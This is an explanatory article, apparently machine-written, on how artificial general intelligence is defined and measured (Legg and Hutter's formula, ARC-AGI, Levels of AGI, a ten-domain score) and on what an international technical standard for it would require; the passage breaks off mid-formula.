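# Artificial general intelligence: how it is defined and whether it needs international standards

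## What AGI and technical standards are

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI with roughly the breadth and level of human cognitive ability. Researchers have used the term for about twenty-five years without agreeing on a definition. For most of that time the disagreement mattered little because nobody had a system that came close. In September 2026 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, suggested that AGI had arrived or was imminent with its new model, Astra. Musser, in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* (2026), pointed out that AI met some older definitions of AGI several years ago, but that today's systems still lack faculties that others require.

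A technical standard is an agreed document that fixes terms, measurements, procedures or requirements. For example, ISO 668 sets the dimensions of shipping containers so that ports worldwide can handle the same boxes. Anyone who wants to write a standard for AGI first has to define the term, to settle which systems the standard covers.

### Where the term came from

The earliest known use is in a paper about war. Mark Gubrud, then at the University of Maryland, wrote it for a 1997 conference on molecular nanotechnology. Gubrud (1997), in *Nanotechnology and International Security*, argued that two technologies could set off an arms race that nuclear deterrence would not contain: molecular machines that copy themselves, and "advanced artificial general intelligence". By the latter Gubrud meant AI systems that match or exceed the human brain in complexity and speed, that can acquire general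 knowledge and reason with it, and that can stand in for a human mind "in essentially any phase of industrial or military operations". The examples were running a mine or a factory, piloting an aeroplane, analysing intelligence data and planning a battle. Such a system did not have to resemble a brain or be conscious. It only had to replace one. (A Google DeepMind paper, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, quotes this definition without the words "industrial or military", which makes it sound a good deal more peaceful than it was.)

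The phrase was later coined again independently. Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on AI with abilities at the human level and beyond. According to Goertzel's *Who coined the term “AGI”?* (2011), the working title was "Real AI", which seemed too controversial, so Goertzel emailed friends for suggestions. Shane Legg, a former employee who later co-founded DeepMind, proposed "Artificial General Intelligence". Goertzel dates this to "2002 or so", while Burnell and colleagues, including Legg, date it to 2001. Goertzel heard about Gubrud's paper only years later.

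Goertzel gives two reasons why the editors didn't choose "strong AI", the obvious alternative. Its opposite, "weak AI", is a disparaging name for a program that beats grandmasters at chess, and philosophers already used "strong AI" for a thesis about whether a machine that behaves as if it had a mind really has one. The new term also pleasantly echoed the "g factor", the general mental ability that IQ tests try to measure. Goertzel and Pennachin's book, *Artificial General Intelligence*, came out in November 2006 with a 2007 copyright date, so most histories give 2007.

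Gubrud and the two editors defined AGI somewhat differently. The book's opening chapter, Pennachin and Goertzel's *Contemporary Approaches to Artificial General Intelligence*, describes a program that solves complex problems in many different domains and controls itself, "with its own thoughts, worries, feelings, strengths, weaknesses and predispositions". It should also learn from experience and get better at kinds of problems that are new to it. Gubrud's definition depends on whether a machine can take over the job, so a factory controller with no inner life would meet it but fail a strict reading of the editors' definition, which calls for a self-directing mind that learns.

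The word "general" is also a problem because, as Goertzel concedes, no real intelligence, including human intelligence, will ever be totally general. Pennachin and Goertzel give the example of probability, which most people estimate badly in the abstract but much better when the same problem comes up in a familiar social situation. In practice, then, somebody has to decide how general a system must be to count as AGI.

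### Narrow AI, superintelligence and recursive self-improvement

Narrow AI is AI built for one task or a small family of tasks. Goertzel (2007) believed the term came from the inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil. Pennachin and Goertzel list chess, medical diagnosis, driving, algebra and theorem-proving as typical cases. Some papers written for international bodies call it "artificial narrow intelligence", or ANI.

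Musser explains that a system's generality is separate from its level of ability. A pocket calculator is narrow but superhuman at arithmetic, while the first large language models (programs trained to predict text) were general but barely articulate. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google, whom Musser interviewed, concludes that AGI arrived when machines began to have language. Someone who thinks AGI is mainly about breadth will date it years earlier than someone who also requires human-level performance, even if they agree on every fact about the systems.

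Superintelligence is AI at a higher level than AGI, greatly exceeding human cognitive performance in almost every field. Goertzel told Musser that the human level is "an arbitrary point", and the early AGI researchers fully expected machines to pass it. Many writers now treat AGI and superintelligence as the same thing. *Strong Artificial Intelligence*, an article from the US Marine Corps University, uses both terms for an intellect far beyond humans in every relevant domain. By that definition, a system that equalled a competent professional in every field would not be AGI, so a rule about AGI would not cover it.

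The Millennium Project, a think tank that has pressed for international rules on AGI, published *International Governance Issues of the Transition from Artificial Narrow Intelligence* in 2023. The study defines artificial superintelligence as AGI that has become independent of humans and pursues its own goals without human control. Under this definition, a vastly capable system that obeyed its operators would not count as superintelligence, however dangerous those operators were. It seems better to define superintelligence by ability alone and treat control as a separate question, since regulators will want to ask it about weaker systems too.

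Recursive self-improvement (RSI) is a process in which AI systems do more and more of the work of building their own successors. In 1997, Gubrud described how AI systems with human-equivalent knowledge and reasoning could work as engineers on their own improvement, outdo the human engineers and set off an "explosion of intelligence". In the Millennium Project study, Goertzel gives the same order of events, with human-level AGI first, then self-rewriting, then superintelligence.

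That order is plausible, but the concepts don't require it. A system that was superb at programming and AI research but mediocre at everything else could drive RSI without being general. An AI with the abilities of an average adult might add little to its makers' research. The Millennium Project's own definition of AGI makes this possibility easy to miss, because it requires the system to be able to edit its own code.

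### What a technical standard is

*Standards for AI Governance* (Cihon, 2019) uses Kenneth Abbott and Duncan Snidal's definition of a standard as "a guide for behavior and for judging behavior". Experts write standards together, usually in a committee under a standards body. The three most important bodies for AI are the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), which works with ISO on information technology, and the IEEE, a professional association of engineers best known to the public for the Wi-Fi standard.

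A law binds everyone in a country's territory, and courts enforce it. A treaty binds the states that join it, and usually binds companies only when those states pass their own laws. A company policy binds only that company, which can change it at will. A technical standard binds nobody by itself, but becomes binding when a law, treaty or purchase contract requires it. Cihon gives the example of the treaty on the safety of life at sea, which refers to ISO product standards and so makes these voluntary standards part of states' obligations to each other.

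Companies follow some standards out of self-interest. A device that ignores the Wi-Fi protocol, for example, won't connect to other devices. They have less reason to follow environmental standards, because a factory can save money by ignoring them while other people breathe the pollution. Yet ISO 14001, a standard for environmental management, had over 360,000 certifications in 171 countries in 2017, although certification could cost upwards of $100,000 per facility. Companies paid largely because a certificate improved their standing with regulators. Cihon takes this as evidence that voluntary standards can lead firms to accept real costs, but also warns that their effect is limited, since ISO 14001 has not solved the larger environmental problems.

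### Four kinds of standard

*Terminology* standards fix what words and symbols mean. For example, ISO 3166 sets two-letter country codes, so "CH" on a parcel means Switzerland to every postal service. The code only prevents misunderstandings and carries no judgement about Switzerland.

*Measurement* standards specify how to obtain a number. Laboratories determine a sunscreen's sun protection factor, for example, by comparing the dose of ultraviolet light that reddens protected skin with the dose that reddens bare skin. Two laboratories that follow the same method should get similar figures. The method does not cover whether factor 15 is enough for a day at the beach.

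*Process* standards describe how an organisation should work. ISO 9001 certification, for example, means that an assessor has checked how a firm manages quality, including whether it keeps records and follows up complaints. It does not guarantee that the firm's products are good.

*Performance requirements* specify a result that the product must achieve. For example, a bicycle helmet standard limits the shock that reaches a dummy head when a tester drops the helmet onto an anvil. The manufacturer can use any foam as long as the helmet passes.

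Published standards often mix these kinds, and the helmet limit would be useless without an agreed way to measure the shock. But the differences matter for AGI because a committee can finish one kind and leave the others undone, which is roughly the present position. ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology* (2022), usually called 22989, defines AGI as a type of AI system that "addresses a broad range of tasks with a satisfactory level of performance". According to a note, people often use the term in a stronger sense, for systems that can do every task a human can. The standard defines narrow AI just as briefly, as a system focused on defined tasks to address a specific problem. These are dictionary entries, so the reader must decide how broad the range of tasks has to be and who judges whether the performance is satisfactory.

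### What a rule needs from a definition

A dictionary entry is enough for a conversation. A rule that imposes duties on somebody needs a definition with five parts:

1. the ability meant;
2. the level of that ability required;
3. the test that shows whether a system has reached the level;
4. the person or body that judges the result;
5. the consequence of a positive verdict.

Take an invented rule that has all five:

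> A developer must wait 60 days before releasing an AI system if the national testing institute finds that the system completes unfamiliar office tasks as well as the median office worker. The institute must use a sealed set of 500 tasks and give the system the same tools and time limits as the workers.

The rule needs to specify both the tasks and the level of performance. Without "unfamiliar office tasks", it doesn't say what a system must do as well as the median worker, so the developer will suggest arithmetic and its critics will suggest plumbing. If the rule names the tasks but leaves out the median worker, it may cover any chatbot that can draft a letter.

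Without the sealed set and its conditions, the developer can determine the result by choosing the test. Practice on published tasks can raise the system's score. A developer that wants to avoid the 60 days can lower the score by switching off the system's tools. Burnell and colleagues observe that the intelligence a tester attributes to a model depends on the harness, the software built around it. They ask for tasks that developers have not seen, human volunteers who work under the same conditions as the machine, and an independent third party to audit both tasks and results.

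Without the institute, the developer could announce that its system fell short while a rival announced that the system passed, and neither finding would have more authority. Without the 60-day delay, the institute could reach a sound verdict, but it would change nothing. The more severe the consequence, the better the other four parts must be. A country might accept a test that wrongly flags one system in ten if the result is a two-month delay, but it would want much stronger evidence before it imposed a permanent ban.

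Gubrud's definition specifies only an ability and a level. The ISO/IEC entry also specifies an ability, but describes the level only as "satisfactory". Neither was meant to serve as a legal rule, and a legislator who copied either one would still have to write most of the rule.

No international standard defines a test for AGI. The 2022 edition of the ISO/IEC terminology standard is still current, though under review. A draft amendment, ISO/IEC's *Information technology* (2025), would add definitions of "foundation model", "large language model", "prompt" and other generative AI terms, but no test of general ability. Red Hot Cyber's *Artificial General Intelligence (AGI)* (2025) called a research study by a team from 29 institutions "the first global standard" for measuring AGI, but a study becomes a standard only when a standards body adopts it.

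The closest work under way is at the IEEE, which has three relevant projects. One would set criteria for measuring the perception, cognition and learning of foundation models (large models that developers adapt to many tasks), inspired by human IQ tests. Another, which IEEE approved in December 2025, would give AI agents a common benchmarking framework. The third, *Recommended Practice for Levels of Artificial Intelligence Capabilities*, would sort AI systems into levels after testing them in typical settings such as personal computers, mobile phones and robots. If the working group finishes it, a regulator could take an ability, a level and a test from it, at least for those settings. The regulator would still have to appoint someone to judge whether a system had reached that level and decide what follows from the judgment.

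## Defining general intelligence as the ability to learn new tasks

The ISO/IEC entry doesn't specify which tasks a general system must be able to do. A definition can avoid having to list them by measuring how well a system handles tasks that are new to it. Such a definition could cover a machine that works nothing like a human mind, and a developer couldn't satisfy it just by adding one skill after another. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed a formula of this kind in 2007. It applies to any machine, but nobody can compute it. François Chollet's 2019 proposal led to the ARC-AGI tests. In November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra got a full score on the latest of these tests under one set of conditions and 70.3% under another.

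### Universal intelligence

In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) condensed earlier definitions into the statement that intelligence measures "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". The agent is whatever acts, and the environment is whatever it acts on, such as a game or a maze. After each action, the environment returns an observation and a reward, which is a number for how well things are going. Legg and Hutter use rewards because a tester can't assume that a machine understands instructions, just as one can't assume that a dog does.

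In one of their examples, a player guesses how many heads two tossed coins will show and keeps the coins if the guess is right. With fair coins, the best strategy is to always guess one. If the coins are heavily biased, an intelligent player will notice after a while and change the guess.

The formula adds up an agent's results over all environments:

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)} \, V_{\mu}^{\pi}$$

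- π (pi) is the agent.
- μ (mu) is one environment, and E is the set of all environments that a computer program can describe and whose total reward never exceeds 1.
- V is the total reward that agent π can expect in environment μ, so it lies between 0 and 1.
- K(μ) is the complexity of the environment, meaning the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it.
- Υ (upsilon) is the result, the agent's universal intelligence.

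The term with K is a weight. Each extra bit of complexity halves it, so simple environments count for much more than complex ones. There are infinitely many environments, so they can't all have the same weight. Legg and Hutter justify favouring the simple ones by appealing to Occam's razor, the principle that one should prefer the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. Given the numbers 2, 4, 6, 8, an intelligent person expects 10. A fourth-degree polynomial can fit the same four numbers and give 58 next, but that answer would be marked wrong on an IQ test. The weighting is meant to favour agents that expect the simpler pattern. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) welcomes the attempt to relate intelligence to performance in many environments but rejects this appeal to Occam's razor.

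The weighting can rank a narrow agent above a broader one. Suppose there are only three environments, with complexities of 1, 2 and 3 bits and therefore weights of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. An agent that earns the full reward of 1 in the simplest environment and nothing in the others scores 0.5. An agent that earns 0.5 in all three scores 0.5 × (1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8) = 0.4375, so it ranks lower even though the first agent fails completely in two environments. The second agent would need about 0.57 in each environment to catch up, because the simplest environment outweighs the other two combined. This ranking is hard to reconcile with the "wide range of environments" in the verbal definition.

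The formula handles narrow skill at a complex task better. IBM's Deep Blue could only play chess, which is complex enough that the formula gives it little weight. Legg and Hutter conclude that Deep Blue has very low universal intelligence, lower even than that of a crude program that keeps a table of which actions have produced rewards so far.

The complexities also depend on the language in which programs are written. A language with a built-in command for chess, for example, could describe the game in a few bits. The definition of K therefore includes a *reference machine*, an idealised computer that runs the programs. Legg and Hutter argue that the choice of machine hardly matters, because a translator program lets one such machine run another's programs. Switching machines then adds at most the translator's length to K, and that length is the same for every environment.

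That's true of K, but K is in an exponent. Ten extra bits divide an environment's weight by 1,024. In the toy case, a change of two bits is enough to reverse the ranking. Suppose that a different reference machine gives the same three environments complexities of 3, 2 and 1:

| Rewards in the three environments | Score with complexities 1, 2, 3 | Score with complexities 3, 2, 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0 | 0.5 | 0.125 |
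| 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.4375 | 0.4375 |
| 0, 0, 1 | 0.125 | 0.5 |

The agents behave identically in both columns. A standards committee that adopted the formula would have to pick a reference machine, and that choice could determine which of two systems scored higher.

Even then it could not calculate the scores. Finding K for an environment would require checking whether any program shorter than the best one known gives the same description. Some of those programs run forever, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can tell which ones. A program that has run for a year might still produce the description, so there is no general way to show that the shortest description found so far is the shortest possible.

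Legg and Hutter call their formula a definition rather than a practical test, and say that any test could try an agent in only a finite sample of environments. In *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011), Legg and Veness worked on approximating the formula and described turning it into a test as "not straightforward". The AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) mentions a related proposal, Hernández-Orallo and Dowe's Anytime Universal Intelligence Test, which uses computer-generated interactive environments.

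A more basic problem for defining AGI is that the scale has no mark for the human level. The highest score belongs to AIXI, Hutter's theoretical agent that considers every possible environment and always takes the action with the highest expected reward. AIXI is not computable either. Nobody knows where humans would score, but Legg and Hutter suggest that they may not score especially high compared with some learning algorithms, because much of the brain is specialised for information from the human senses.

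### Skill-acquisition efficiency

Universal intelligence takes little account of how an agent acquired its abilities. A slow learner loses some reward at the start of each environment, but the formula has no term for the years of practice or thousands of hand-written rules an agent may start with. *On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) instead defines intelligence as how efficiently a system gains new skills over some range of tasks. This measure has to account for the system's priors (the knowledge it starts with), its experience, and how far the new tasks differ from what it already knows.

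On this view, skill alone is weak evidence of intelligence, because a developer can produce almost any level of skill by giving a program enough built-in knowledge or practice. Two programs that start with the same knowledge might reach the same standard at an unfamiliar card game, one after twenty hands and the other after twenty million. They would be equally skilled, but the one that learned faster would be far more intelligent.

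Chollet's definition doesn't require a list of human abilities, but it still relies on a comparison with humans. Chollet argued that intelligence is always relative to some range of tasks, so testers should compare general AI with human intelligence and give it similar basic knowledge. Human intelligence then provides a reference level, which universal intelligence lacks. The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded with Mike Knoop, defines AGI as a system's ability to acquire any skill that a human can, as efficiently as a human can. The Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) uses this definition and describes how the tests apply it.

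### The first two ARC-AGI tests

ARC-AGI-1 appeared alongside Chollet's paper in 2019. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and in every pair the same hidden rule turns the first grid into the second. The test-taker has to find the rule, such as filling every closed shape with red, and apply it to a new grid. The puzzles need no language or schooling, only what psychologists call core knowledge, such as the idea that objects persist and some basic geometry. Each puzzle is unique, so memorising answers doesn't help.

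*ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that two people who tried the private puzzles scored 97% and 98%. The winning program in a 2020 contest got about 20% by searching through combinations of hand-written operations. Language models that answered straight away also did poorly, however large they were. OpenAI's o1 and o3, which reason at length before answering, were the first to do much better.

ARC-AGI-2, from March 2025, keeps the grids but requires several steps of reasoning per puzzle. People take about 300 seconds per puzzle on average, compared with 30 for the older ones. The best competition entry scored 24% in 2025. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the winner a year later scored 91.25%. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an entry that scored 87.22% on the public leaderboard using an open model, only four graphics processors and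 no internet connection. Several copies of the model wrote and tested small programs for each puzzle, and another copy revised their answers.

The Foundation suspects that part of the most advanced models' progress came from practice rather than an improved ability to learn. A developer can have a model generate and solve similar puzzles, check the answers automatically, and train the model on the successful reasoning, repeating this millions of times. When the Foundation tested Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, the model's reasoning used the ARC puzzles' number code for colours ("Green (3)"), although the prompt mentioned neither the test nor the code. This strongly suggests that the training data included ARC puzzles, though perhaps by accident.

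Chollet's definition compares skill with the experience needed to acquire it, but the test measures only skill. It relies on the puzzles being so new that experience can't help much. If a model has trained on a million similar puzzles, a high score may reflect very inefficient learning.

### How ARC-AGI-3 works

The Foundation responded by replacing the puzzles with small video games, which it launched in March 2026. Each game shows a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. The player has up to five keys and an undo button, and can click on cells, but isn't told what these controls do or how to win. The player has to explore, work out the rules, guess the goal and reach it, over a series of levels that build on each other. The games are turn-based, so fast reflexes don't help. They contain no words, numbers or familiar symbols such as keys or flowers.

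There are 135 games. The 25 public ones are easier, and they serve only as a demonstration because anyone can train on them. The other 110 are private and deliberately different from the public ones. The Foundation uses half of these, the "semi-private" set, to test commercial models and the other half for its competition.

To score a level, the Foundation compares the number of actions the AI took, *a*, with a human baseline, *h*:

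$$S = \left(\frac{h}{a}\right)^2$$

The score for a level is the baseline number of actions divided by the number the AI takes, squared. If the baseline is 10 actions and the AI takes 20, it gets 25%. If it takes 100, it gets 1%, so blind trial and error earns almost nothing. Later levels count for more than earlier ones, and caps prevent an AI from making up for unfinished levels by completing others in very few actions.

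The Foundation paid members of the public to play the games at a test centre in San Francisco. Ten people tried each game for the first time, and a game qualified if at least two of them finished it. "Humans can solve 100%" therefore means that each game has been finished by some ordinary people. It doesn't show that a typical person would finish them all. The baseline for each level is roughly the median among the players who completed it, so it excludes everyone who got stuck.

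The score also counts only moves in the game. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) points out that a model can therefore reason for an hour over one move without penalty. The Foundation considered measuring efficiency by time, computation or risk, but chose actions because they allow a direct comparison between people and machines. The comparison looks very different when efficiency is measured in money. One run of GPT-6 Astra over the 55 semi-private games cost $26,098, or about $475 a game. Human participants were paid about $13 per attempted game, plus $5 for each one they finished.

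### From under 1% to 100%, and the part played by the harness

When ARC-AGI-3 launched, the best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5%. GPT-6 Astra came less than six months later and scored 62.7% in one set-up and 99.9% in another, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026) reported that in November its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, became the first model to reach 100%. The figures for the later models in this table come from Faisal.

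| Model | Standard harness | Provider's adapter |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon (Google DeepMind) | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 81.2% | no figure given |

The two columns differ mainly in what information the model keeps during a game, which can take hundreds of turns. The standard harness is the same for every company's model and carries forward only the notes the model writes. The adapter uses memory features that the provider built for its own model. These features preserve the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condense the history when it gets too long.

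The adapter mattered more than the model's reasoning effort setting. GPT-6 Astra scored 96.7% with the adapter even when its reasoning effort was set to "none", but only 62.7% under the standard harness at maximum effort. The adapter runs were also faster, and on the games that the model solved both ways, they used about half as many tokens (the units of text that a model processes).

ARC Prize reports both figures because the standard harness allows a like-for-like comparison of models, while the adapter gives a better idea of what a model can do with its maker's own tools. The adapter seems fairer in one respect for comparing models with people, since the human players could remember their earlier thinking and didn't have to reconstruct it from notes. But ARC Prize believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games under the standard conditions too, which no model in the table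 has yet done.

Some harnesses give a model much more help than a memory. Before the launch, researchers at Duke University built one around a large reasoning model, working from a few public games. It raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% in a variant of one game, but in another game the score stayed at 0%. The Foundation also published a program that gets 100% on all the public games by replaying human moves. In such cases the score partly measures the work of the people who wrote the software, which is why the Foundation originally planned to allow no harnesses on its official leaderboard.

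The provider adapters are different because they provide memory, which is useful for almost any long task. Better record-keeping also helped a much weaker model. Frieder's entry for ARC-AGI-3, which used an open model and a single graphics card, kept files of confirmed rules, rejected guesses and reusable scripts, and scored 75.56% on the competition's public leaderboard. Still, a rule with a threshold of 90% on ARC-AGI-3 would cover GPT-6.2 Astra with the adapter but not without it.

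### Why a full score would not prove AGI

OpenAI's announcement of the model, *GPT-6 Astra*, described ARC-AGI-3 as saturated, citing the 99.9% score. That is fair on the test's own terms, because with the adapter and at maximum effort, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. The Foundation had expected people to remain more efficient than AI even after AI could finish the games, and ARC Prize acknowledges that this was wrong for the best models.

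But it had said from the start that saturating the test would not prove that a system is AGI, and it doesn't claim that Astra is AGI. The games have fixed rules, a definite way to win and a small set of possible actions, and most work outside a game has none of these. The definition of AGI covers *any* skill that a human can acquire, whereas the test samples one family of tasks. A poor score under fair conditions is therefore good evidence against a claim to AGI, but a perfect score removes only one objection to the claim.

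In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Gary Marcus (2026), a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of the AI companies, called the result impressive and made the same point. He expected many failures on open-ended real-world tasks, and users' experience with the next version fits this prediction. To win at ARC-AGI-3, a model has to infer an unstated goal. Yet Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, found that GPT-6.2 Astra has great trouble working out what its user wants. This is one blogger's assessment rather than a controlled test, but it suggests that skill at finding goals in a game may not carry over to ordinary requests.

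*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) is more sceptical of the whole approach, and warns that the ARC-AGI tests may measure aptitude for one class of abstract puzzle instead of general intelligence. The history of the tests gives this some support, since systems that still had obvious gaps elsewhere beat each version. The Foundation responds to this problem through its method, designing each test to expose a remaining gap between AI and people and replacing the test when the gap closes. ARC-AGI-4, which it plans to launch in early 2027, is meant to measure whether AI can come up with genuinely new ideas. This is a sensible way to direct research, but it gives regulators no final test for deciding whether a system counts as AGI.

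## Defining AGI by comparison with human abilities

The ARC-AGI games cover one family of tasks. A definition that requires human-level ability in every area has to cover more, and the most direct way to write one is to list human abilities and compare a machine with people on each. Google DeepMind published a scheme of this kind in 2023 and a second one in March 2026. In between, a large group of researchers proposed a score out of 100, and a critic proposed a stricter way to calculate it. The four schemes differ in which people they compare machines with and in whether strength in one ability can make up for weakness in another.

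### Levels of AGI

"Levels of AGI" (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) proposed grading AI systems on two dimensions instead of classifying them as AGI or not, much as engineers grade self-driving cars by their level of automation. *Performance* is how well a system does a task compared with people. *Generality* is the range of tasks on which it reaches a given level of performance.

| Level | Performance | Narrow example | General example |
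|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | SHRDLU, an early rule-based program | ChatGPT in 2023 |
| 2. Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri | None |
| 3. Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly | None |
| 4. Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue | None |
| 5. Superhuman | Better than every human | AlphaFold, which predicts protein shapes | None (this would be superintelligence) |

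The percentiles refer only to adults who have the relevant skill. A system's English writing, for example, is compared with that of adults who are literate and fluent in English. The overall rating depends on the minimum level the system reaches on most tasks, so a Competent AGI must do at least as well as the median skilled adult on most cognitive tasks, though it may be superhuman at some. Morris and colleagues rated the chatbots of September 2023 as Emerging AGI because they could write short essays and simple code competently but were weak at mathematics and often got facts wrong. A September 2025 revision renamed Level 4, originally "Virtuoso", but the newest chatbot in its table is Google's Gemini, from late 2023, which is also rated Emerging.

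"Competent" is more demanding than it sounds. An ordinary accountant may match the median skilled adult in accountancy, cooking and conversation, but not in contract law, Latin or organic chemistry, where the comparison is with people who know the subject. No human being would qualify as a Competent general intelligence if the list of tasks included every profession, though a great many would if it consisted mainly of everyday tasks.

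The rating depends on the list of tasks, and Morris and colleagues didn't write one. They thought the job too complex for one team and wanted a wider range of people to take part. They also didn't fix the proportion of tasks that a system must pass, saying only that it would be very high but probably not 100%. And they left open whether some tasks should be compulsory, such as learning a new skill or knowing when to ask for help. If none are, a system that can't learn anything new might still qualify by doing 95% of the listed tasks.

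It is much easier to show that a system has not reached a level than that it has. A critic only has to find tasks that people can typically do and the system can't. To confirm a level, testers would need what Morris and colleagues call a living benchmark, and would keep adding new tasks to it until any remaining failures were too obscure to matter.

Others have criticised how the scheme handles breadth. In *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) replace the two columns, narrow and general, with five levels of generality. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of ways to classify AI agents, explains that these levels depend on the number and diversity of tasks an agent has mastered. The criticism is fairer to the table than to the definition behind it, since a "range of tasks" is already a matter of degree. *Definitional alignment before capability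 alignment* points out that there is no agreed procedure for changing the levels or choosing the tests, so both remain tied to the laboratory that invented the scheme, which also builds AI systems. This problem would matter more to a regulator than how the scheme handles breadth.

Morris and colleagues rate autonomy separately from ability, on a scale that runs from a tool that a person fully controls to an agent that acts alone. An Expert AGI that only answered questions would therefore keep its rating. Greater ability makes higher levels of autonomy possible, but the people who deploy a system can still choose a lower one.

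### A score out of 100

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) lists the abilities on which to compare AI with humans. It defines AGI as AI that at least equals a well-educated adult in "cognitive versatility and proficiency", meaning the breadth and level of its mental abilities. Its 33 authors include Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of modern AI research, and Gary Marcus, a critic of AI companies.

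Hendrycks and colleagues took their list of abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, the basis of most modern intelligence tests. The theory uses factor analysis, in which psychologists give many different tests to many people and look for groups of tests on which the same people tend to do well. Each group suggests an underlying ability, such as short-term memory or visual processing. They adapted the theory into ten domains and made each worth 10% of the total score, with 100% meaning AGI.

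| Domain | Example of a task | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Say what happens to a glass bottle dropped on concrete | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Find the warranty period in a document | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Solve a calculus problem | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Plan a trip that meets several conditions | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Put a list of nonsense words in alphabetical order | 2 | 4 |
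| Long-term memory storage | Recall an address mentioned earlier in the day | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List many uses of a pencil | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Find the way through a maze | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Say whether two made-up words rhyme | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Copy as much text as possible in a minute | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

Each domain has parts that are scored separately. In on-the-spot reasoning, GPT-5 earned full marks for deduction, planning and working out what other people know. It got half marks for induction and none for adaptation, which involves inferring an unstated rule for sorting cards from being told "right" or "wrong". In memory retrieval, it got 4 points out of 6 for producing ideas fluently and 0 out of 4 for avoiding invented facts.

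GPT-5 scored zero for memory storage because it stopped learning when its training ended, and each new session began without any memory of earlier ones. In *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* (2025), Adam Khoja, one of the 33 authors, and the writer Laura Hiscott judged this the only gap that needed a breakthrough. They expected ordinary engineering to close the others, including those in vision, where the best models did only slightly better than chance at telling whether a video was physically possible.

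Both totals are out of date. In August 2026 the website of Hendrycks and colleagues still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5, so none of the models that set off the AGI claims of that autumn has an official score. Results on other tests can't substitute for one. For example, abstract puzzles like those of ARC-AGI belong to on-the-spot reasoning, where GPT-5 already had 7 of the 10 points, so a perfect score in that category would have raised its total only to 60%. In its September review of the AGI claims, the AGI Society noted that nobody had directly evaluated GPT-6 Astra on some of the proposed dimensions of general intelligence.

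Khoja forecast a 50% chance that a company would release a model scoring above 95% by the end of 2028, and an 80% chance by the end of 2030. In a later note on Khoja and Hiscott's essay, Khoja wrote that the latest models had made these forecasts seem more likely to be right. A model could still have a serious weakness at 95%, because it could reach that score with only half the points for long-term memory storage.

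Hendrycks and colleagues explain that 100% represents a highly proficient person who has mastered everything in the battery, which a college degree doesn't guarantee, so a score of 57% doesn't mean "57% of a human". Many well-educated adults would miss the sample questions on the molecular geometry of sulphur tetrafluoride and the role of Iran's Guardian Council. Burnell and colleagues object that existing efforts of this kind lack robust comparisons with human performance. Without scores from a sample of people, nobody knows how far below 100% a typical graduate would fall.

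Giving each domain a tenth of the total score is another choice, and Hendrycks and colleagues concede that other weights could be reasonable. Within the domains, moving a mouse pointer quickly and adapting to an unstated rule each earn one point. If memory storage counted for 20% and the other nine domains shared the remaining 80% equally, GPT-5's score would fall from 57% to about 51%. If it counted for nothing, the score would rise to 63%. Whether GPT-5 met a legal threshold of 60% would therefore depend on the weight given to memory storage.

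### Averaging uneven abilities

However the abilities are weighted, adding up the scores lets strengths in some offset a weakness in any other. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that a system that scored 90% overall but zero on memory storage would have a form of amnesia. They compare intelligence to an engine, whose power depends on its weakest part, and recommend publishing the score for each ability alongside the total.

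*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (Fourati, 2025) proposed changing how ability scores are averaged. With the ordinary (arithmetic) mean, a high score can fully compensate for a low one. A system with 90 in one ability and 10 in another averages 50, the same as a system with 50 in both. The geometric mean multiplies the scores and takes a root, which gives the uneven system √(90 × 10) = 30 and the balanced one 50. The harmonic mean penalizes unevenness more and gives the uneven system 18.

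GPT-5's profile has ten scores, so its geometric mean is the tenth root of their product:

$$\sqrt[10]{90 \times 100 \times 100 \times 70 \times 40 \times 0 \times 40 \times 40 \times 60 \times 30} = 0$$

Multiplying by zero wipes out everything else. Full marks in the other nine domains wouldn't change the result.

Fourati puts these averages into one family, the generalised means:

$$\text{AGI}_p = \left(\frac{s_1^p + s_2^p + \dots + s_n^p}{n}\right)^{1/p}$$

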